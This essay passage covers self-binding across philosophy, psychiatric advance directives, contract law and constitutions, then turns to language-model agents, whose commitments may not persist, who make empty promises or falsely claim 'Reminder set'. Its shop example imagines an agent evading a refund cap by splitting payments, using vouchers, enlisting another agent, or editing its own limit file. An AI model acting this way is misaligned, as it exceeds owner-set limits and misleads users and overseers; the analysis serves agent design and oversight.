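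Meacham also considers what he calls a cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. If Eve followed this theory and would have bound herself to ten pieces given the chance, she would take ten and refuse the eleventh. She would stay in Eden, but she would give up a piece worth 1/2,048 even though eating it could not get her expelled.

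## What entitles an earlier self to bind a later one

If Eve bound herself to ten pieces, her later selves would have little to complain about, because they all want what the first Eve wants. Ulysses would complain bitterly once he could hear the Sirens, and the strength of the ropes doesn't affect whether his complaint is justified.

A "binding" move can be one that the later self can't get around, or one that the earlier self had a right to make. Whether the later self can get around it depends on locks, fees and how firmly a friend refuses to give up a password. That doesn't settle whether the earlier self had the right, since a kidnapper's rope holds a man just as well as a rope he asked for. An obligation can also exist without any restraint, as when someone who has promised to repay a loan owes the money even though nothing stops her from spending it.

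### The Russian who expected to change his mind

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking her is only his later self. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document. She might well refuse, out of loyalty to the young man she married.

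Parfit contrasts the Russian's case with that of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, and Parfit says much the same about Odysseus at the mast. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Most people believe someone of sound mind can always release others from the promises they made to him. If the Russian can't release his wife, it must be because he is not, in some sense, the person she made her promise to.

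Parfit finds that sense in what he calls the Complex View of personal identity, on which a person's survival is like a nation's. Once historians know how far the people and institutions of England changed after the Norman Conquest, they have nothing more to discover about whether the same nation survived. Similarly, a man is connected to his younger self by memories, intentions he carries out and lasting traits of character, and he can have more or fewer of these connections. The rival Simple View holds that any future person either is you or isn't, however many connections there are.

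The Complex View also gives the older man an argument against the younger one:

1. What matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees.
2. When a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it may matter less. (People owe less to distant cousins than to brothers.)
3. A man who has lost the ideals he lived by is only weakly connected to the man who had them.
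4. Nobody can bind someone else by making a promise.
5. So the young man can't bind the older one.

Parfit comes close to accepting this. If someone promises help on behalf of himself and all his later selves, Parfit thinks it plausible to reply that the promiser can bind only his present self. But Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes such conclusions more plausible. One could accept that view and still hold that later selves inherit commitments, as some people think children do from their parents.

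### Whether the older man is someone else

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the connection between the younger and the older man has become so faint. Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians* that the older man has lost his socialism but not all his memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to her husband, "not only to the socialist aspect of him". He therefore keeps some power to release her from it. But nobody can say how much, and a partial release is little help to her because she must either consent or refuse.

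The young man's saying that his ideals are essential to him doesn't settle whether they are. He knows how much he cares about them now, but plenty of people say at twenty that they would be nobody without their band and turn out to be wrong. Parfit himself says that the wife can't simply choose to see her husband as two successive selves. She has to find that this describes him better than saying he is the same person.

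Beck also applies the argument to the wife. She is perhaps twenty years older too, so if time has made her husband a different person, it may well have done the same to her, in which case she no longer has to keep the young wife's promise. And if his change of ideals amounts to a death, she is now his widow, but the document mentions only a wife.

Beck's main objection is that Parfit uses the difference between the two selves selectively. Parfit holds that the older man can't release the wife because he is a different person from the young man. But if he is a different person, Beck argues, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance.

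This objection applies more to the document than to the wife's promise, which puts a duty on her and none on him. Even the document doesn't oblige the older man to do anything, though it leaves him without the land. People can't make promises for strangers, but they often leave strangers with fewer options without wronging them, for instance by buying the last seat on a train. Whether they wrong anyone depends on whether the thing was theirs to take. If the Russian had already owned the estates and given them away at 25, his older self would have little more claim to them than a son has to property his father gave away. But he signs away land that he won't own for several years, and on Parfit's view its eventual owner may be someone else.

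Comparing earlier and later selves to strangers doesn't rule out all self-binding. An earlier self may use up what belongs to it, even if a later self would have liked to keep it. But the earlier self needs a further justification for disposing of what only the later self will have.

### One life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues that even if no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent. Even at a single moment, a person has conflicting desires but only one body to act with. Korsgaard imagines the two halves of a brain disagreeing and sending opposite orders to the limbs, so that neither could get anything done until they agreed. Someone who deliberates also thinks of herself as choosing among her desires, not as waiting to see which one moves her to act.

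The same need to act connects a person to her future. Careers and friendships take years, so anyone who pursues them already identifies with the person who will carry them on. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." On this view, the young Russian is starting something he expects to finish, rather than giving orders to a stranger.

Korsgaard would compare a person to a state rather than to a nation, because the citizens of a state have adopted procedures for deciding together. The comparison also suggests a limit to her reply. A state remains the same state when a new parliament repeals an old law, and the parliament can repeal it because it now speaks for that state. If the two Russians are one agent, the older man can say that he now speaks for that agent, and his wife should listen when he releases her. The unity that helps to justify binding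 oneself therefore also helps to justify releasing oneself, which is the old difficulty about promises to oneself.

For Korsgaard, someone can change drastically and remain the same person if she brings the change about herself, even by having an operation to cure her cowardice. If a surgeon altered her character without her involvement, the continuity that matters would be lost. By this standard, much depends on how the Russian lost his ideals. If he read and argued his way out of socialism, his wife should probably let him revoke the document. If wealth eroded his ideals without his noticing, the young man has a better case for holding him to it. This may be what the young man feared, since in Parfit's 1984 version of the story, quoted by Beck, he speaks of his "corrupted later self". But most people's politics change through a mixture of argument and comfort, and Korsgaard notes that it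 is hard to separate the changes people make from those that happen to them.

Another reply appeals to narrative identity, the idea that people unify their lives through the stories they tell about themselves. Matsumura (2014), in *Binding Future Selves*, uses it to argue that people can usually fit even large changes into a single life. The older Russian might say that he was an ardent youth, then had to keep an estate running through bad harvests, and learned from it. In that story, signing the document is something he did and now regrets. Matsumura thinks narrative identity supports enforcing agreements, partly because planning for the future is so important to it.

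But a change of mind can fit into a good life story as easily as a kept promise can. Saint Paul's story would not have been better if he had gone on persecuting Christians. Narrative identity gives the older man a reason to admit that the document is his, but he can admit that and still ask his wife to tear it up.

### Close selves and distant ones

An earlier self can therefore easily justify binding a later self that will share its values, but it will seldom need to, because the later self will probably carry out the plan anyway. If the later self's values will be very different, the plan may fail without a binding move, but making one looks more like imposing one person's wishes on another.

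Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, comes close to describing this problem. Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which their parents can violate by closing off important options. Viganò gives later selves a similar right to pursue their own principles. A later self with new core principles may abandon the earlier self's plans, and would be inauthentic if it kept to them. If its principles haven't changed, it has no reason to abandon the plans. The later self is thus justified in abandoning them in just those cases where the earlier self would most want to prevent it.

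Viganò asks an earlier self to preserve only what a later self would need whatever its principles were, such as health, education and an adequate income. The earlier self may close off other options, since it has principles to pursue too. A girl who wants to be a professional athlete may train hard, but she should also get an education. By this standard, the Russian could probably give away his estates if he kept enough to live on. Feinberg was more permissive, and thought that an adult's present autonomy takes precedence even over his own probable future good.

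Two selves can disagree sharply about one choice and still be alike in nearly everything else, so the conflict is less severe than it looks. In October, Nora has the same friends, memories and long-term hopes as in September, but she wants to spend her £1,000. Ulysses differs from the man who gave the order mainly in having one overwhelming desire. Both cases call for a binding move, and in both the later self is close to the earlier self who would make it. The Russian is a harder case because his disagreement about the land is part of a wider change in what he values.

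It also matters whether the earlier self will return. Ulysses will be himself again once the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens, and he will have to live with whatever he did near the island. The young socialist may never return to be glad or sorry about what became of the land.

### Agreeing to treatment in advance

People with episodic severe mental illness sometimes write Ulysses contracts, also known as self-binding directives. While they are well, they instruct clinicians to treat them during a future severe episode even if they refuse at the time. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, report that supporters have promoted such directives since the 1970s, and that laws in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia have started to provide for them.

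Suppose Marta has bipolar disorder, and in past manic episodes she spent her savings and avoided doctors for weeks. She writes a directive asking to be taken to hospital early next time. If clinicians wait until she has clearly lost the capacity to decide about treatment, she may already have spent the money. If they act sooner, they may be forcing treatment on a competent adult who tells them to stop. According to Gergel and colleagues, this is the main worry that has held such directives back.

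A test of capacity separates the two kinds of case that Parfit described. If illness has impaired Marta's judgement, her refusal is like Ulysses' begging. If she still has capacity, she is more like the older Russian, and she may have changed her mind. Some proposals would enforce the directive in either case, or would use risk as the test instead of capacity. They require a much stronger claim about what Marta's earlier self was entitled to do.

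In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. One question was whether it is a good idea for someone's care plan to apply "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Among respondents, 77% said yes, 10% said no and 13% were undecided. Gergel and colleagues analysed the reasons written down by 565 respondents, many of whom gave more than one. Of these 565, 463 (82%) were in favour, 37 (7%) were ambivalent and 65 (12%) were against.

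| Reason or concern | In favour | Ambivalent | Against |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illness distorts a person's thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| A person's thinking can still be valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Directives are hard to write or apply properly | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Directives threaten rights, autonomy or respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter wrote of periods of depression or mania, "I'm a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions". On Parfit's view, this might be a reason to doubt that the well self may bind the ill one. But the respondent meant that clinicians should follow the well self's plan. The respondent seems to think that the ill self judges badly and that the well self will return, and neither belief requires the two selves to be different people.

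Opponents disputed the claim about judgement. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote, and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another was happy and productive when manic and thought depression was by far the more destructive state. A directive that covered only depression might suit this person, but they doubted that a psychiatrist would agree to leave mania out. Others feared they would change their minds while well and forget to update the plan. Regular reviews would help keep it up to date.

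The survey is better evidence of why people hold their views than of how common each view is. The response rate, including carers, was under 6%, and 87% of those whose reasons Gergel and colleagues analysed were white British. Respondents also read, at the start of the question, that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably fairly well when they filled in the form, so the answers come mainly from the selves who would do the binding.

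About a third of the 565 respondents had been detained under mental health law, so they knew first-hand what compulsion is like. The share was 36% among supporters and 25% among opponents, but with only 65 opponents this difference could be chance. An earlier report on the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. It also found that 88% wanted to plan their care in advance, although 64% had not done so.

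Only 12 people worried about whether clinicians could be sure that a patient had lost capacity. Gergel and colleagues take the responses to show widespread confidence that severe illness brings a clear change in a person's thinking. That may be too hopeful, since respondents had to say only why they held their view, and most answered briefly. But the answers, including one supporter's comment that "It gives back the power to me," do count against the position of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The committee wants to abolish involuntary treatment and also supports people's right to plan ahead, but some people plan to have involuntary treatment.

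### Regret and contracts

Marta's directive mainly concerns her own care, but a contract gives someone else a claim. Courts usually enforce contracts against people who have come to regret them, and as Matsumura explains, they look at what the parties intended when they made the agreement. This seems to give the earlier self authority over the later one, though much of the justification comes from the other party's claim. If a builder has already bought the timber for a porch, the customer owes him something even if she no longer wants it. The American judge Richard Posner defended treating a person's selves as connected on the ground that contracts and criminal punishment benefit society, an argument that doesn't require any view about what makes those selves one person.

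The law professor Anthony Kronman, whom Matsumura discusses, distinguishes disappointment from regret. Suppose a singer agrees to perform at a casino for three years. If the audiences are small, she will be disappointed, but she can still see why she signed. If she converts to a religion that condemns gambling, she may regret the contract because it now seems senseless to her, even though the casino is all she expected. Kronman thinks forcing her to perform after her conversion would be a kind of self-enslavement and could destroy her confidence in her ability to make lasting commitments. He would still allow a court to make her pay damages.

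Under a damages rule, the singer can leave the casino if she pays compensation. She inherits a debt from her earlier self, but she doesn't have to act against her convictions every evening, and the casino recovers some of its loss. This seems a fair way to divide the burden when someone's values have changed a great deal and another person has relied on the old ones.

A Massachusetts court went further in *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000). A couple had signed fertility clinic forms on which the wife had written that she would receive their frozen embryos if they separated. When they divorced, she wanted to use the four that were left, and the husband objected. The court found that the forms weren't a binding agreement between the spouses. It added that it would not have enforced even a clear agreement if that would make someone a parent against his will.

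Matsumura thinks such rulings treat the person who made the agreement and the person who now objects as different selves, and points out that this doesn't explain why the later self should win. Parenthood was as central to the husband's life when he signed as when he changed his mind. Siding with his later self also defeats his wife's expectations and makes it harder for other couples to plan. A New York court had enforced a similar form in 1998.

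The Massachusetts ruling may have a better defence that doesn't rely on the idea of different selves. The singer could pay the casino to release her, but money is a poor substitute for a child, and a man can't undo becoming a father. A court therefore has to choose between two permanent losses, the husband's if it enforces the agreement and the wife's if it doesn't. It can decide which loss would be worse without deciding which of the husband's selves is the real one.

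### Constitutions

Some writers have described constitutions as self-binding on a larger scale. The American senator John Stockton called them "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments", and Friedrich Hayek compared a constitution to Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk.

Elster later doubted the comparison partly because a society can amend or ignore its constitution. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which Rothwell quotes, he also warned against treating a society as if it were one large individual. He wrote that constitutions "may bind others rather than being acts of self-binding", and added that no electorate had ever set up regular elections to protect itself from its own impulses.

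His doubt seems well founded. Americans live under clauses that came into force in the eighteenth century, when many people opposed them and many more had no vote. Peter Drunk and Peter Sober are the same person, and one can argue about whether the older Russian is the same person as the younger one, but Americans today are clearly not the people who adopted those clauses.

Defenders of the comparison usually reply that citizens have chosen their constitution indirectly. Rothwell thinks that they and their critics both wrongly assume that a commitment is real only if people impose it on themselves. She argues that whether someone is committed is often outside that person's control. If so, a constitution can commit people who never chose it. But this leaves open what gave an earlier generation the right to commit them.

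Viganò's standard for individuals suggests a partial answer. A clause that protects elections or free speech preserves something later citizens will need whatever they want, whereas a permanent ban on income tax would impose one generation's policy on later ones. The founders of a state therefore have a better claim to protect elections than to ban income tax, although they bind strangers in both cases.

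## Whether a software agent's commitment reaches its later self

The older Russian at least knows that he signed a document, but a software agent built on a language model may have no record of its earlier commitment when it makes its next choice.

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the text it produces depends only on the text it receives in that call. Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with a scaffold of prompts, memory, document retrieval, tools such as a payment system, and control flags (settings that the surrounding program reads). The scaffold selects the text the model receives at each step, so the agent's later self is whatever the scaffold gives the model at the next choice.

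Suppose Ruth owns a lamp shop and uses such an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. On Monday the agent writes to her, "I won't refund more than £100 without asking you." On Thursday a customer wants £300 back for a broken chandelier. The scaffold sends the model the customer's email and the order, but not Monday's exchange, and the agent pays the £300. Monday's promise played no part in Thursday's choice. The agent hasn't given in to a temptation, as Ulysses would have, or lost its ideals like the Russian. Bennett's trust game assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise.

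### Commitments in a store

Earlier designers of software agents drew on Bratman's account of plans to build belief-desire-intention agents, which keep separate records of their beliefs, their desires, and the courses of action they have committed to. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque defined an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop a goal.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, compared three such rules:

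- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has carried it out.
- A single-minded agent also drops an intention that it no longer believes it can carry out.
- An open-minded agent keeps an intention only as long as it still has the goal.

If Nora stopped caring about her savings in October, an open-minded Nora would spend the £1,000. A single-minded Nora would leave it alone as long as she could still save it. Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has done what it intended, assuming it doesn't hold any intention for ever. If its beliefs are true, it really will have done so.

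Rao and Georgeff's later paper, *BDI Agents* (1995), describes a program that runs in a loop. In each cycle, it lists the options that new events have created, adopts some as intentions, and carries out the next intended action. It then deletes the intentions that have succeeded or become impossible. Until it is deleted, an earlier commitment stays in the store that the program uses whenever it acts.

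Sydney airport was testing a software agent that scheduled aircraft landings. Once the agent had chosen a landing order, it kept to that order until every aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. It therefore could not abandon a workable order just because a better one had appeared. Rao and Georgeff rejected recalculating whenever the wind changed, as classical decision theory would have required, because the wind may change again during the calculation. They also rejected never reconsidering, since a plan can become useless halfway through.

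An agent can store its commitments and still manage them badly. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) adapts Cohen and Levesque's example of a household robot. The first version of the robot drops each task when somebody gives it another. The second puts off every task until the last moment and finds the shop shut. The third keeps a timetable but can't rearrange it, so a three-hour cleaning job that starts at noon makes it miss the shopping at two. All three have a record of what they agreed to do. Ruth's agent has a more basic problem, because its record may never reach the model.

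### Occurrence and co-instantiation

Perrier and Bennett (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*. They describe the scaffold's state at each step by the text in the model's context window, the contents of memory, the control flags, and any documents the scaffold has just retrieved. A step might be one call to the model, one tool use or one search.

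People describe agents in general terms, such as "a careful assistant that follows Ruth's refund rules". A grounded identity translates such a description into concrete conditions on the scaffold. Here there might be two, one for the £100 limit and one for a rule that refunds go only to the card used to pay. A condition is active at a step if it is present in a way that can affect the model's next output. If Ruth's limit is in a memory file but the scaffold hasn't copied it into the text the model reads, it isn't active.

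A conversation or a task covers many steps, which Perrier and Bennett call a window. They distinguish two ways in which an identity can be present in a window:

- Occurrence means that each condition is active at one or more steps in the window.
- Co-instantiation means that at least one step in the window has all the conditions active together.

The distinction comes from *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (Bennett, 2026), which asks whether the parts of a conscious moment have to exist at the same instant. The distinction applies to refund rules whatever the answer is.

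Co-instantiation implies occurrence, because if all the conditions hold at one step, each of them holds at some step. The reverse doesn't follow. In a window of two steps, condition *p* might hold only at the first and condition *q* only at the second, so each occurs but they never hold together. Similarly, in logic, "possibly *p*" and "possibly *q*" don't imply "possibly both". The household robot, for example, can afford groceries or cleaning equipment but not both. Van Zee and colleagues therefore require an agent to believe that it can carry out all its intentions jointly.

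Perrier and Bennett's main example extends the two-step case. One condition is active on every even step and the other on every odd step. With Ruth's rules, it looks like this:

| Step | £100 limit | Original card only | Both together |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | active | not active | no |
| 1 | not active | active | no |
| 2 | active | not active | no |
| 3 | not active | active | no |

The weak persistence score is the share of windows in which every condition occurs, and the strong persistence score is the share in which all the conditions occur at the same step. If one condition occurs at every even step and the other at every odd step, any window of two or more steps contains both, so weak persistence is 1. No single step has both conditions, so strong persistence is 0.

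If Ruth asked about the limit on an even step and about the card on an odd one, she would get the right answer both times. But on an even step the agent might send £80 to a stranger's card, and on an odd step it might send £300 to the right card.

Perrier and Bennett conclude that such an agent will fail any task that requires it to apply both constraints together. Some tasks, however, let the agent apply them one at a time. It could rule out every refund above £100 in one step, pass the remaining options to the next step, and there choose one that goes to the original card. This method fails if the second step can bring back an option that the first has excluded.

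Ordinary features of scaffolds can keep conditions from being active at the same time. Many agents retrieve documents that resemble the current question, so an email about a chandelier may bring up the assembly instructions but not Ruth's limit. Perrier and Bennett prove that adding retrieval can raise weak persistence if it finds missing rules, but can lower strong persistence if long documents push rules out of the context window. The size of the window also matters. If each rule takes up at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and there is room for 1,000, at most 20 rules can be active at once, so an agent with 21 rules that exist only as text in its context would have a strong persistence of 0.

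### The step at which the agent chooses

Even a perfect strong persistence score doesn't guarantee that a commitment is active when the agent needs it. The score only requires all the conditions to hold at the same step somewhere in the window, which may not be the step at which the agent acts. Suppose Ruth's agent takes ten steps to deal with the chandelier. If both rules are active at the third step but neither is active at the eighth, when the agent issues the refund, the window still counts in full towards strong persistence.

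This is clearer for a commitment with only one condition, where occurrence and co-instantiation are the same. The £100 limit could score 1 on both measures and still be missing every time the agent issued a refund. Ruth would do better to examine only the steps at which the agent decides on a refund, using one-step windows, because a stored commitment restricts a choice only if it is active when the agent makes that choice.

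A commitment may not restrict the later choice even when it is in the model's input. Perrier and Bennett write in the abstract of the published version that co-instantiation is necessary but not sufficient for constraints to govern behaviour jointly. A rule in the input can have little effect on the model's output, particularly when the input is long.

One remedy is to keep every rule present at every step. Bennett proves that if each condition holds at every step in a window, they all hold together at every step in it. A developer can try to ensure this by pinning a short block of rules to every prompt. If that works, it doesn't matter at which step the agent chooses.

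Perrier and Bennett also set out a procedure for measuring persistence in real agents:

1. Choose a description of the agent and translate it into conditions on the scaffold.
2. Record which conditions are active at each step.
3. Choose the windows and calculate the two scores.
4. Compare the scores with the agent's answers to repeated questions about itself.

The first step needs care because if Ruth's developer translated the limit as "memory contains a note about the limit", the record would show the limit as active at every step even if the model never received the note.

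The paper contains proofs and this procedure, but Perrier and Bennett leave measurements of deployed agents to future work. They show that an agent can recite each of its commitments without ever applying them together, but not how often this happens.

### Empty and unanchored commitments

Some promises fail even earlier, because nothing in the agent's scaffold could carry them out. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise empty if it concerns an action after the current turn and neither the agent's tools nor the timing of its runs can bring that action about. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent hands control back.

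A software agent's promise can be empty in three ways. The agent may have no means of doing what it promised, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool. It may promise to act at a time when it won't be running. Or it may promise that somebody else will act, for example that a colleague will call back, when it has no way to pass on the request.

If the agent has a suitable tool, the promise is feasible, but the agent still has to use it. A promise to send a reminder at nine is anchored if the agent sets the reminder in the same turn, and unanchored otherwise. Tang and colleagues also count false claims, such as "Reminder set" when the agent hasn't set one.

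They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite promises of this kind, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and gave them to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters in five set-ups. They used another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to identify the promises in the replies. They then applied fixed rules to decide whether each set-up could fulfil those promises, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the unclear cases. The table gives the share of replies with an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false claim. In these tests, the four models had a general assistant's prompt that didn't mention what would persist after the turn.

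| What the agent has | Replies that failed |
|---|---:|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools (clock, calculator, document search) | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to refer cases to staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty promise and another 8.7% a false claim. In 41.2%, the model declined openly or explained how users could do the task themselves. The failure rate ranged from about 35% for Qwen3.5 to 60% for Ministral 3.

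Of the promises that needed a tool call, the models left 7.6% unanchored with a scheduler, 8.6% with a memory, and 2.3% with referrals to staff. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of a reminder.

GPT-6.1 Sol did much better when Tang and colleagues tested it separately. It failed in 4.4% of replies without tools, and it left 1.2% of its promises unanchored when it had a scheduler. However, it judged its own replies, and the uncertainty range for the 1.2% figure includes zero. Gemma 4, one of the smaller models, left no promises unanchored when it had a scheduler, although Tang and colleagues say that unanchored promises remain in every model.

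The 45.9% failure rate is probably too high. Two people labelled a sample of replies to test the automatic checker. It had caught 92% of the failures they found, but they agreed with only 69% of the failures it reported. Allowing for these false alarms, Tang and colleagues put the failure rate without tools at 31.5% or more. They also wrote about half of the requests from templates, and models failed on those about twice as often as on requests taken from voice-assistant commands.

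These rates apply to people who ask for something to happen later. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, users rarely made such requests, and the assistants made an estimated 0.39 empty promises per 1,000 replies.

### "I'll get back to you"

A binding move needs later options to restrict. A plumber who says "I'll get back to you" isn't forced to call, but he will still exist tomorrow, he may remember what he said, and he could lose a customer if he doesn't call. When an agent with no scheduler and no memory writes the same sentence, its program stops at the end of the turn, so it can't later call or decide not to unless the user writes again. If she does so in a new conversation, the model receives her message without the promise.

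An empty promise is therefore even weaker than the costless promise in Bennett's trust game, because player *a* in that game still has a later choice to make.

Storing or scheduling something changes this, but how much depends on the tool. In the set-up with a scheduler, Tang and colleagues gave the models two tools. One creates a reminder, which reaches the user at the stated time without any further decision by the model. The agent has no tool for cancelling the reminder, so creating one comes close to a binding move. The other tool schedules a task, which restarts the agent at the chosen time with an instruction. The later self then sees the commitment but still has to act on it.

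An agent can save a note that a user is allergic to shellfish, but the note can affect a recipe in the next conversation only if the agent looks it up. Tang and colleagues count the promise to remember as anchored once the agent has saved something. In Perrier and Bennett's terms, the commitment is then in the store but not yet active.

An anchored promise can also fail for simpler reasons. Tang and colleagues checked whether a model had called a suitable tool, not whether it had entered the right details, so a reminder for the wrong day would count as anchored. The tools were simulated and no task came due, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents keep anchored promises.

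### Rules in the prompt and permissions outside it

Ruth could enforce her £100 limit in several ways. For Perrier and Bennett, a constraint can be a policy in the model's text, a flag or a disabled tool, and any of these can count as part of an agent's identity. The three forms have very different effects on what the agent can do.

| Arrangement | What the agent can still do on Thursday |
|---|---|
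| A note in memory | refund £300, perhaps without receiving the note |
| A rule in every prompt | refund £300, though it is less likely to |
| A gate that blocks refunds unless the rule is in the prompt | refund £300, but only with the rule in front of it |
| A payment system that rejects refunds above £100 | refund up to £100 |
| No permission to issue refunds | refund nothing |

Only the last two remove the option of refunding £300. A rule in the prompt affects which option the model is likely to take, so it works more like changing a preference than tying a rope. It can still work very well, perhaps better than Nora's September decision to leave her savings alone, because the prompt makes up much of the later self. The gate, which Perrier and Bennett suggest for making commitments reliable, removes only the option of acting without the rule.

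Suppose 10,000 customers ask for refunds above £100 that Ruth hasn't approved. The rule requiring her approval is missing from the prompt 2% of the time, and the agent then pays half of the requests. When the rule is present, the agent breaks it once in a thousand requests. It will make about 100 improper refunds because the rule was missing and about 10 despite having it. Better retrieval could prevent most of the 100 but not the 10. A payment system that rejects refunds above £100 would prevent all of them.

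Tang and colleagues tested a written rule by adding an instruction to the prompt never to promise a later action without a tool call to back it. When the models had no tools, this lowered the failure rate by 40.6 percentage points, to about 5%, but more than a quarter of replies still failed when users asked the models to remember something. When the models had a scheduler, the instruction lowered the failure rate by only 4.4 points, and the rate at which they refused requests they could have carried out rose by 8.8 points. Just telling the models what would persist after the turn lowered the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% without tools and made no difference with a scheduler.

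By contrast, no set-up included an email tool, so no model could send an email, whatever its instructions. Replies still contained promises to send emails. An agent that lacks a tool can still talk about using it, so its own account of its limits is poor evidence of what they are.

Tang and colleagues also tested a check on the finished reply. If the check found a failure, the model had to rewrite its answer before the user received it. This lowered the failure rate by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, where wrongful refusals rose by less than one point. The check replaced unsupported promises with honest statements, but it never called a tool, so it didn't cause any promise to be kept.

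Withdrawing a permission, like other forms of compulsion, blocks good actions along with bad ones. If Ruth's agent can't issue refunds, it can't repay a customer who is owed £20, and she has to handle every refund herself. If only refunds above £100 are rejected, the agent can still handle the small ones.

How well the limit works also depends on how easy it is to get round. An agent that can't refund £300 in one payment might make three payments of £100, send a £300 voucher or ask another agent with wider permissions. If it can edit the file that contains the limit, the full refund takes only one more step.

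If Ruth sets the limit herself, she is binding the agent, as the engineer did by building a fuse into the investment machine. For the agent to bind itself, its scaffold would have to include an action that lowers its limit and none that raises it again. This fits Perrier and Bennett's model, in which a tool call can change any part of the scaffold's state. The agent could then lower its limit on Monday, and the limit would still hold on Thursday even if nothing in the agent's text mentioned it.

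A software agent's binding move would earn the other side's trust only if they could check it. A customer who reads "I can't charge your card again until the lamp ships" can't tell whether the payment system blocks the charge, the prompt forbids it, or the model invented the restriction. If the payment system confirmed the block, the customer would be in the position of Bennett's player *b*.

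## What a persistent identity lets a software agent change

Ruth's £100 limit could also be part of what makes her agent the agent it is, since Perrier and Bennett allow a grounded identity to include rules of this kind. The agent would then have to respect the limit for as long as it stayed the same agent. But it could still drop the limit and become a different agent, just as a bachelor can marry and stop being a bachelor.

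Suppose an agent's identity is a description that fits it only while certain conditions hold in its scaffold. A change preserves that identity if all those conditions still hold afterwards. For example, a scaffold with ten on-off settings has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible configurations. If the identity requires three particular settings to stay on, the other seven can vary, and 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 configurations preserve it. Each additional fixed setting halves that number, so if all ten are fixed, only one configuration remains and the agent can't change at all.

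A condition can restrict a combination of settings without fixing any one of them. If Ruth requires at least one of two fraud checks to be on, 768 configurations remain. If she requires the two checks to match, 512 remain, but an agent that changes one setting at a time can't go from both on to both off without temporarily breaking the condition. Whether it is still the same agent afterward depends on whether it has to meet the condition at every step or only before and after the change.

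### Constitutive and enforced limits

These figures count the configurations in which the agent would still be the same agent, though it may be able to reach all 1,024. Under a constitutive limit, changing a condition produces something that no longer counts as the same agent, whereas an enforced limit prevents the change. Either limit can exist without the other. For example, the payment system might cap refunds at £100 even though Ruth would still consider the agent the same one with a cap of £200.

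A binding move has to remove an action from the agent's later options, so it can only produce an enforced limit. Suppose the agent's identity file contains the sentence "I never refund more than £100 without asking Ruth", and the agent can rewrite the file. On Thursday it deletes the sentence and refunds a customer £300 for a chandelier. By the definition, Ruth's original agent no longer exists, but the customer still has the £300.

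The original agent deleted the sentence while all its conditions still held, so an action that led straight to paying £300 was open to it. Someone might object that the original agent never had the option of paying, because a different agent paid. This objection resembles Shapiro's claim that a real decision makes the alternatives unavailable, but it doesn't account for the deletion.

A constitutive limit can still influence an agent that cares about remaining the same. An agent that values its identity at 50 will keep the sentence if deleting it would gain 40, but delete it if the gain would be 60. An insurer that covers only the agent it approved could have a similar effect on Ruth. In both cases, the prospect of losing the identity discourages the change without preventing it, so the identity is a commitment device but not a binding move.

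Making the file read-only would stop the agent from deleting the sentence, but the agent could still refund £300 after reading it. Ruth has to decide whether she wants to protect the description or the behaviour it describes.

### Restoring a description

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides what can change in a long-running agent into five layers, of which the self-description is only one.

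| Layer | What it contains | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | the model's basic abilities | only its behaviour |
| Post-training | its usual conduct, including what it refuses | only its behaviour |
| Self-narrative | prompts and files that describe the agent | the whole text |
| Memory | what the agent has stored and how it selects it | the contents, but not their effect |
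| Weight changes in use | alterations to the model itself | its behaviour, and saved versions |

Tallam scores how hard a layer is to govern with the formula

*μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

where *μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* how strongly it affects the others, *r* how easily people can reverse a change and *o* how easily they can see one. With values that Tallam chose for illustration, the self-narrative scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weight changes 0.90. The self-narrative changes most often of all, but anyone can read it and put it back.

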